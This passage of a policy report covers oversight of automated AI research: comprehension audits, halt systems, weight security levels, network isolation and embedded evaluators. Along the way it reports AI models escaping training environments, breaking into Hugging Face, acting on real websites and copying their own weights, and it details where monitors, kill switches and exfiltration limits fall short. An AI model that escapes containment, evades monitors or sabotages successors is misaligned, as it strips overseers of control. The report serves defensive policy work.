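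But if the two monitors have the same blind spots, the second adds nothing, and one flaw still gets through every day. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that using a different verifier does not ensure independence. Models from two companies may have learned from much the same text and code, so nobody can assume in advance how much a second provider helps. Staged sabotage tests could estimate this by counting how often both monitors miss the same planted fault.

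AI review can help staff oversee much more work, but it cannot give them the understanding that Clymer and colleagues ask for. It may even reduce that understanding, because staff who see only what a monitor flags will know less and less about the rest of the work.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing for that understanding directly, through a comprehension audit. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it. As in the oral defence of a thesis, they would have to answer in a meeting, without using AI. One piece of work may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs, but whoever directed it and accepted the results would answer for all of it.

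At least one responsible person must understand each key aspect, but nobody has to know everything. The group must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but only needs to be familiar with the findings and their analysis. The auditors do not expect the group to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the industry as a whole knows.

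If the group fails an audit, it must stop developing that work and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem, though it can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. These rules give the audits a practical advantage over measures such as the share of code that AI writes, for which nobody has established what level is too high.

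Some evidence suggests that people understand the work less well than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and cleaner code may need fewer of them. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. Evidence from inside the frontier companies is mostly anecdotal. For example, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

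Auditors would examine only a sample, so they would be much better at finding a widespread decline than an isolated lapse. Suppose the example developer's staff finish 500 pieces of research a month and auditors examine 20. If nobody properly understands one piece in ten, the auditors have an 88% chance of examining at least one such piece (1 − 0.9^20). If there is only one such piece among the 500, the chance is 4%. Audits could still make staff more careful, because staff would not know which work the auditors would choose. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

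The most serious weakness of comprehension audits is that they do not require researchers to understand the model's internals. Researchers could explain a training method perfectly well without knowing that it had given the model a bad goal. Nobody today could pass an audit that did require this understanding. Comprehension audits therefore suit code and experiments that people could understand if they took the time, and the company still needs other ways to test the resulting models.

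### A halt that works

On 20 September 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment and reached the internet. Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a replacement, a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), the monitoring system stops a job by sending its number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, finds that it doesn't, and rejects the request.

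This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI aims to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", which means it refuses every request until the service returns. This is a good feature for a regulator to require, because an unreliable halt system would then disrupt the company's own research.

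At 200,000 changes a day, the example developer's agents would make about 21,000 changes in two and a half hours but only about 80 in 35 seconds, so the gain in speed is large. However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor orders a stop. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour could pass before the stop order. Automatic orders are quicker. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

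Recognising that something is wrong can take far longer than either step. In July, OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert nine days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

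A rule could require regular drills, much as building owners must test fire alarms. Staff would start a harmless job, order it to stop without warning the team on duty, and record how long each stage took, from the first sign of trouble to the last output. Some drills should be run with part of the system out of service. A regulator would learn far more from the results than from a statement that the company has a kill switch, which OpenAI could have made before 20 September.

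### Who signs, and what the board must know

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. For automated research, the review before internal deployment matters most.

OpenAI also wants some checks to happen earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI because its behaviour can change unexpectedly with each new level of ability.

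The company still makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which OpenAI is rewriting, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Managers know the work better than any outsider, but they also stand to lose from delay. Ginns and colleagues address this conflict by giving the external panel control over restarting frozen work. A milder rule could leave the decision with managers but require them to record their reasons whenever they overrule their safety staff.

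Stanford Law School argues that directors already risk liability if they neglect this kind of oversight. The argument rests on the law of Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed that they can be liable if they set up no such system at all or knowingly ignore the one they have.

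Two later cases strengthen the argument for AI companies. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Delaware's supreme court let a suit against the directors go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the board had made no effort to monitor food safety, the company's most important risk. The *McDonald's* decision of 2023 extended the duty of oversight to senior officers. Control over research agents is arguably as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. A board that received no regular reports on it, or that heard about repeated escapes and never followed them up, would have a weak legal defence. California's SB 53 makes it harder for directors to plead ignorance, since large developers must share whistleblowers' reports with them every quarter.

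But these suits are very hard to win, because the plaintiff has to show bad faith and not just carelessness. Directors also owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, who usually sue after the company has lost money, so it does little to protect outsiders who are harmed. And a board could probably satisfy a court with a modest reporting system, because Delaware law doesn't require directors to insist on human approval of successors or on a halt within 35 seconds. Legislators could make the duty more useful by listing what the board of a frontier developer must receive, including the times from halt drills, failed comprehension audits and every decision to overrule a safety reviewer.

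## Securing model weights and research secrets

A halt order works only on computers that the company controls. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents were still running on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what was happening. IFP warns that models might soon be able to copy their own weights to rented servers, where nobody could reliably stop them. The company would be equally unable to halt a copy run by someone who had stolen the weights.

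### What needs protecting

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are worth stealing because they condense all the data, computing power and research that went into training. Whoever copies them needs only the model's architecture and some chips to run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. A model that can do AI research is even more valuable, because a rival could use it to develop the rival's own models. The number of copies the rival could run would depend on its chips. With a tenth of the example developer's computing power, roughly the ratio between China and the United States by IFP's estimate, it could run about 2,000 agents, compared with the developer's 20,000.

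Training methods are harder to guard. As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, these methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a researcher can give one away in conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of insights could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. The results of failed experiments are also worth stealing, because a rival can use them to skip expensive ideas that don't work.

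The pipeline that produces a successor model consists of training code, data, tests and research agents. An intruder could do more harm by changing part of this pipeline than by copying it. A small change to the training data could give the next model a hidden flaw, and that model would then help build the one after it.

### Theft, tampering and escape

RAND lists 38 ways attackers could reach a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

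Encryption does little to stop a disloyal employee who is authorized to decrypt the files. More useful safeguards are requiring two people for sensitive operations, keeping logs that no employee can alter, and limiting what each person can access.

A research agent also starts inside the company's systems, with permissions that the company gave it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a misaligned model as a distinct form of insider threat. A company can't check an agent's background or deter it with the threat of prison, but it can record everything the agent does and confine it far more tightly than any employee would accept.

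### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs | Not specified |
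| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; approval by several people; interfaces that make copying difficult | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; output limits enforced by hardware; confidential computing | Four |
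| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; mathematically verified key hardware | Eight |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

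RAND's scale measures protection against theft. RAND deliberately left out tampering, so a company could meet SL3 and still let somebody corrupt its training data. RAND also did not say which models need which level, so a law that adopted the scale would have to specify that separately.

### Newer standards

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published its draft standard a year later. The draft is designed mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, though this does not commit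 their companies to adopting it.

Under the draft, the whole research network has no connection to the outside world. The most sensitive weights are kept in "enclaves" that run only tested and signed code, while AI agents run their experiments elsewhere on the network. This first version has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI. Many defences against spies would also confine a model, but a company could follow the draft fully without planning for a model that sabotages its successor.

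Government guidance is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, released a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The draft is voluntary and meant as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, suppliers and staff to other work. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop that month listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for whole data centres. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum security standard.

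RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 report. It argues that a purpose-built SL5 facility is possible now with proven technology, including "data diodes", which let information travel in only one direction. But such a facility runs finished models. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it poorly suited to research agents that constantly rewrite code, so the report does not show that a company could automate its research at SL5.

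### What companies promise, and what anyone has checked

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommended security roughly in line with SL3 for a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used its own scale, and required "High" security controls for a model rated "High" for self-improvement. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required protection against theft by states for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, but Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

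OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 adds commitments for models that the EU's AI Act covers. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, its coverage depends on legal compute thresholds. The example developer's research model is below the Act's threshold, so a framework of this kind might not protect it.

Companies say more about individual security measures than about the security level they have reached. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. In *Security*, a talk given the same month, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that companies' actual security levels were not public and that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

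There is little independent evidence of how secure AI companies are. IFP judges that well-resourced state groups can already steal weights from AI companies, which would put the companies below SL4, and that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5. This is an informed opinion and is not based on an inspection. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is building mock data centres with frontier companies, which may provide better evidence. From SL3 upwards, RAND's scale calls for an elite outside team with access to the design and code to try to break in, which would be a more direct check. A regulator could require companies to share the results confidentially, since publishing them would help real attackers.

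### How the main measures work

| Measure | Against an outside thief | Against an insider | Against a model leaving its environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Leaves fewer accounts to hijack | Leaves fewer people able to steal | Little effect unless agents also lose permissions |
| Confidential computing | Protects weights on a hacked server | Stops administrators from reading them | Little effect |
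| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down copying | Slow down copying over the network | Slow down self-copying, but not an attack on a website |
| Isolated network | Removes the direct remote route | Leaves portable drives and conversation | Blocks the internet if no hidden path remains |
| Integrity checks | Reveal altered code and data | Work if nobody can approve their own change | Catch unapproved changes to a successor |

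**Access.** Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless only a few tens of people have access to them. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. An interface that lets researchers query a model or run approved experiments without reading its weights would resolve much of this conflict. The example developer's 1,000 researchers could keep working while perhaps 30 people had direct access. Those 30 would need careful vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

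**Confidential computing.** Ordinary encryption protects stored weights, but a chip must decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the hardware that neither the operating system nor the cloud provider's administrators can read. According to a white paper by the security company Irregular and Anthropic, the hardware also produces an "attestation", a signed proof that it is running the expected code. The paper covers only the time when a model is answering requests, and a careless backup could still expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip designs do not account for attackers with physical access, and that someone might combine several permitted operations to extract information that none would reveal alone.

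**Limits on outgoing data.** The weights of the example developer's flagship model take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 10 megabits a second, the copy would take about 18.5 days, which would give the company a fair chance of noticing. The limit has to be in the hardware because an attacker who controlled the software could remove a limit set there.

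A thief could shorten the wait by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, which makes a model four times smaller but usually lowers its quality somewhat. The developer's research model is also smaller than the flagship. If the research model's weights and training data were both scaled down from the flagship's by the same factor, it would take up about 250 gigabytes.

| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
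|---|---|---|
| Flagship, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Flagship, compressed to 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Research model, 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |

The limit must also leave room for legitimate work. If each of the 20,000 agents produces 1.5 million tokens a day, at about four bytes a token, together they produce 120 gigabytes a day, slightly more than the 108 gigabytes a 10-megabit connection can carry in that time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the models' reasoning before their answers leave the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the company could lower the limit to 2 megabits a second, and copying the uncompressed flagship would take 93 days.

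Output limits work much less well for a model that serves the public. A company that sent its customers 10 trillion tokens a day would send out about 40 terabytes, as much data as 20 copies of the flagship. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal use.

**Integrity checks on training.** Before a run, a company can calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved code and data, then confirm that the chips load exactly those files. The SL5 draft also requires the company to hold outside data in a separate area until automated tools and people have screened it for hidden attacks, though the draft acknowledges that nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably. A matching fingerprint proves that a file is the approved one, but not that the approved file was harmless.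 If an agent writes a subtle flaw into the training code and a reviewer approves it, the code will pass every later fingerprint check.

### Taking training off the internet

An isolated network protects against both thieves and escaping models. In August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was moving its riskier research into environments designed so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. Another of its models still escaped in September. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had moved frontier training and evaluation offline. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company's models now practise on a stored copy of the web. An agent can still look things up, but it cannot send anything to a real website.

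Anthropic had taken a similar step two weeks earlier. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is narrower than OpenAI's change, which also covers training.

A claim that a system is offline still needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes setting the company's strongest models to attack its new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these faults, but it found them in an environment it had strengthened to prevent them, and a more capable model may find others. The SL5 draft is stricter because it requires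 an air gap, meaning no connection to an outside network, but RAND's list of attacks includes ways into air-gapped systems.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring isolation, including air gaps, for certain uses and tests of automated research systems. Such a rule should specify which connections may remain and require regular attempts to break out of the isolation. Otherwise, a company could comply by changing a software setting.

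### What tight security costs

OpenAI says its new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of its research jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to the safer environment, although OpenAI moved safety work first. The draft SL5 standard would be more burdensome. Large transfers between enclaves in different cities would have to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Staff would have to test and sign every change to the code that runs inside an enclave.

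Protecting ideas is more disruptive than protecting files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments so that few people know a whole method. At their two highest security levels, a company might have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. A company could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. This would be sensible for many companies because the lower levels are mostly good practice and disrupt the work very little.

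Compartments can also hide danger. In July, the people leading OpenAI's response to an outage did not know that the company's agents had been using a message board. Stricter compartments would make such gaps more common, and an employee who saw only a fragment of the work would have less to report to a regulator. Tighter security can also make outside inspection harder. IFP notes that equipment for verifying what a data centre is doing can give attackers another way in.

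Tight security can also concentrate power. If only 30 people can access the most capable model, those 30 are best placed to misuse it. Requiring two of them to act together helps against a lone offender, but not against a group or a chief executive who gives them orders. Expensive minimum security requirements would also favour the largest companies. A regulator could reduce both problems by reserving the strictest requirements for models that do research at the frontier, and by requiring companies that keep their work secret to accept outside inspection.

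### How much time does it buy?

Guarding weights delays rivals but doesn't stop them. IFP puts the US lead over China at about eight months, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Sytsma (2026) adds in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Spending heavily to protect a model that others will match within a year may therefore look like poor value.

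The argument is weaker if automated research speeds up progress. At ten times today's pace, an eight-month lead would equal more than six years of progress at the current rate. A thief could gain all of it at once, along with the AI system that produced it. But stolen weights would go out of date sooner, so security is most valuable for the newest research models, and a company could relax it as they age.

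A rival may not need the weights, because it can distil a public model by training its own on that model's answers to many questions. IFP says that Chinese companies do this to avoid much of the computing that reinforcement learning requires. It cites a US industry estimate that stopping this could add about seven months to the American lead. The figure deserves some caution, because the companies behind such estimates stand to gain from tougher protection.

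None of the measures for guarding weights prevents distillation through a public service. A developer can limit the number of questions per account and look for suspicious patterns, but a rival can spread its questions over many accounts and several developers. IFP therefore wants companies to share what they find. Companies worry that sharing would break competition law, and a pending bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect them. IFP thinks this protection would come too late, because a company could probably use it only after an expensive stage of a lawsuit. It wants courts to dismiss such cases promptly. IFP also argues that controls on chip exports help, since a small model learns less from a large one.

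A model used only in-house is safer from distillation only if its outputs stay in-house too. The 10-megabit limit that protects the flagship's weights would still let out about 27 billion tokens a day, plenty to train another model on. The SL5 draft therefore treats a model's outputs as something to protect in their own right.

### Testing the guidelines in a government facility

IFP proposes that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND agree on guidelines for protecting weights, particularly at SL4 and SL5, and test them in a government facility. Companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could donate the hardware. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. The highest figure is less than 6% of the example developer's annual research spending.

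Beyond testing, the government could use the facility to run sensitive applications, evaluate models with less risk of escape, and hold a company's most dangerous weights in an emergency. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger national effort to reach the same level of protection.

A pilot is a good way to settle the disagreements among RAND's experts, because officials could measure how much each restriction slows the work and hire skilled attackers to test which ones withstand attack. RAND says with high confidence that its design could protect weights for five years, but a working building might be less secure than the design. The pilot would leave the hardest case untested unless it included research agents that change code and train successors. Before any emergency, Congress would need to decide who may order a company to hand over its weights, what the government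 may do with them, and when it must return them.

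## Bringing in auditors and embedded evaluators

Without independent inspection, outsiders must rely on a developer's own account of how well it guards its weights or supervises its research agents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that making companies publish more would not be enough, because many of the important details are confidential for good reason and need an expert to interpret them. Companies in other industries also have a poor record of checking their own work. The paper proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Several of its 48 contributors work for organisations that would do this auditing, so they have an interest in what it recommends.

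Automated research makes outside checking more important. Outsiders can test a public chatbot but not a model that its developer keeps in-house. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation by accredited private auditors or public bodies.

An outside test is not necessarily an audit. METR worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 and with Anthropic on Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that it did not audit either model. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect the decision to release.

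### Five ways to check a company

| Form | Access it needs | What it can detect | How soon | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Policies, risk reports and records that the company supplies | Contradictions, weak reasoning, missing safeguards | Weeks after the company writes them | The company, donors or a regulator |
| Testing before internal use | The model and enough computing power to run it | Dangerous abilities and some bad behaviour | Before the model starts work, if the company waits | The company, or taxpayers if a public body does it |
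| Periodic audit | Staff interviews, code, computing records | Gaps between policy and practice | Every few months or every year | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, training runs, offices and staff | Problems as they develop, including in models the company never releases | Days | The company, donors or a levy on the industry |
| Supervision by a regulator | Whatever the law allows officials to demand | The same problems, with the power to order a change | Days, if officials work on site | Fees on the industry, or taxpayers |

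Testing before internal use could stop a dangerous successor from starting work, but it examines only the model. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from one component. A research model could pass every test and become risky a week later if the company lets it rewrite the tests for its own successor. A periodic audit covers the whole organisation but can come too late. The example developer could train a new small research model every six days, or about 60 between annual audits.

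Embedded evaluators can watch a training run as it happens, but without a regulator to act on their findings they can only report. Under a supervisory regime, the regulator's staff can demand information and have wide discretion over what to require, so they can respond to a danger that no written rule covers. Peter Wills argues for this approach in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). This discretion makes it harder for companies to predict what the regulator will want, and officials can use it to be lenient as well as strict.

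### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and cover risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

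Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit can currently prove that a developer has no hidden research project. A regulator that required level 2 would still need other safeguards, such as whistleblower protections and records of chip purchases, to catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. US nuclear plants offer a closer model.

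The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Federal rules give them free office space and the same immediate access as the plant's regular employees. They watch tests and repairs, read the operators' records and walk through the plant unannounced. The commission pays them, recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry, and limits how long an inspector can stay at one site. The commission can also fine a plant or order it to shut down.

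At the largest US banks, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work on the premises all year. They read internal risk reports, question managers and give the bank a confidential rating. They can also tell managers to correct a weakness before the bank has broken any specific rule, and the agency can follow up with a formal order. Fees on banks also fund this supervision.

Both systems have failed badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, even though resident inspectors had been at the plant for years. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Giving inspectors access does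 little good if the officials who receive their findings hesitate to act.

### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The criticism is fair because a nuclear inspector's access rests on federal law, while METR needs Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic has already ended one of METR's exercises midway.

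AI evaluators also have less to measure against than nuclear inspectors, who can compare a pump's pressure with a figure in the plant's licence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An AI developer may also change its training methods every week, whereas a reactor keeps much the same design for decades.

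The amount of work is another difference. Suppose six evaluators joined the example developer, whose agents make 200,000 changes a day. If each reviewed one change every half hour for eight hours, together they would see 96, or about one in 2,000. Bank examiners face a similar problem with loans and deal with it by concentrating on the bank's controls. Embedded evaluators could do the same by ordering a surprise halt drill, planting sabotage to see whether the monitors catch it, or checking how the company decides which changes need human approval.

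An evaluator also learns things that are valuable to competitors. Knowing how one nuclear plant maintains its pumps gives another plant little advantage, but knowing a successful training method could save a rival AI company months of work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily accepted outside evaluators, but on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

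The METR team has six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

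These terms are better than those for METR's assessment of research acceleration, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. But the redaction category for model architecture could still matter a great deal in automated research, because the strongest evidence that research is speeding up may be a description of what the researchers discovered.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, two months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of that promise. The assessors get access to only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities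 within it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Tough tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it verifies the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also makes problems that only employees know about harder to publish.

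### What AB 1 would change

California's AB 1 would require large frontier developers to have embedded evaluators. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state would assign them. The most important difference from the voluntary arrangements is that a company could not choose a lenient evaluator or lawfully go without one.

Even if the state assigns the evaluators, how much they can see still has to be decided. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sets a useful standard. It calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, offices and staff as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders. For automated research, this access should cover models of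 every size. AB 1's duty to assess models before internal use wouldn't cover the example developer's small research model, but an evaluator with full access could still examine how the developer uses it.

The bill would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one. Companies would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include the kinds of loss of control that occurred in the summer of 2026. An evaluator who discovered that a company had concealed an escape could therefore report a specific breach to an office able to respond.

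In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators. The administration published its report in November, and Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 follows the report's recommendations.

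*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes several other proposals, which differ in who does the checking and what the company has to prove.

| Law or bill | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, passed in July 2026 | Private auditors | Whether the company keeps its own promises |
| Mass Wins Act (Massachusetts bill) | Private verifiers | Compliance every year; catastrophic risk about every four months |
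| AB 1 (California bill) | Evaluators assigned by the state, inside the company | The company's practices, on a continuing basis |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, as introduced) | Private auditors | For the largest developers, whether their practices are good enough |
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with federal safety requirements |

A company can satisfy the Illinois test more easily by promising less. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for the largest developers, but auditors would need a defensible definition of "good enough". The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, also relies on private verifiers.

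Some favour private verifiers because government hires slowly and politics could interfere with its staffing and funding. But government evaluators don't risk losing clients, and they answer to an agency that can impose penalties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs told Irwin in the autumn that the bill would let government do some of the work until enough private organisations exist. This order is sensible because officials who have done the work will be better at judging the private firms that take it over.

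### Too few people can do the work

All of these plans need people who understand frontier training but do not work for a frontier company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that the AI world "is a very small one" and that very few people can answer both technical questions and questions about how companies govern themselves. The evaluation methods also need work. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them.

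Paying for embedded evaluators is a smaller obstacle than recruiting them. If the example developer had 20 embedded evaluators and each cost $1 million a year, as its own researchers do, the total would be $20 million, or a third of 1% of its research budget. But frontier companies want to hire the same people and can offer them shares as well.

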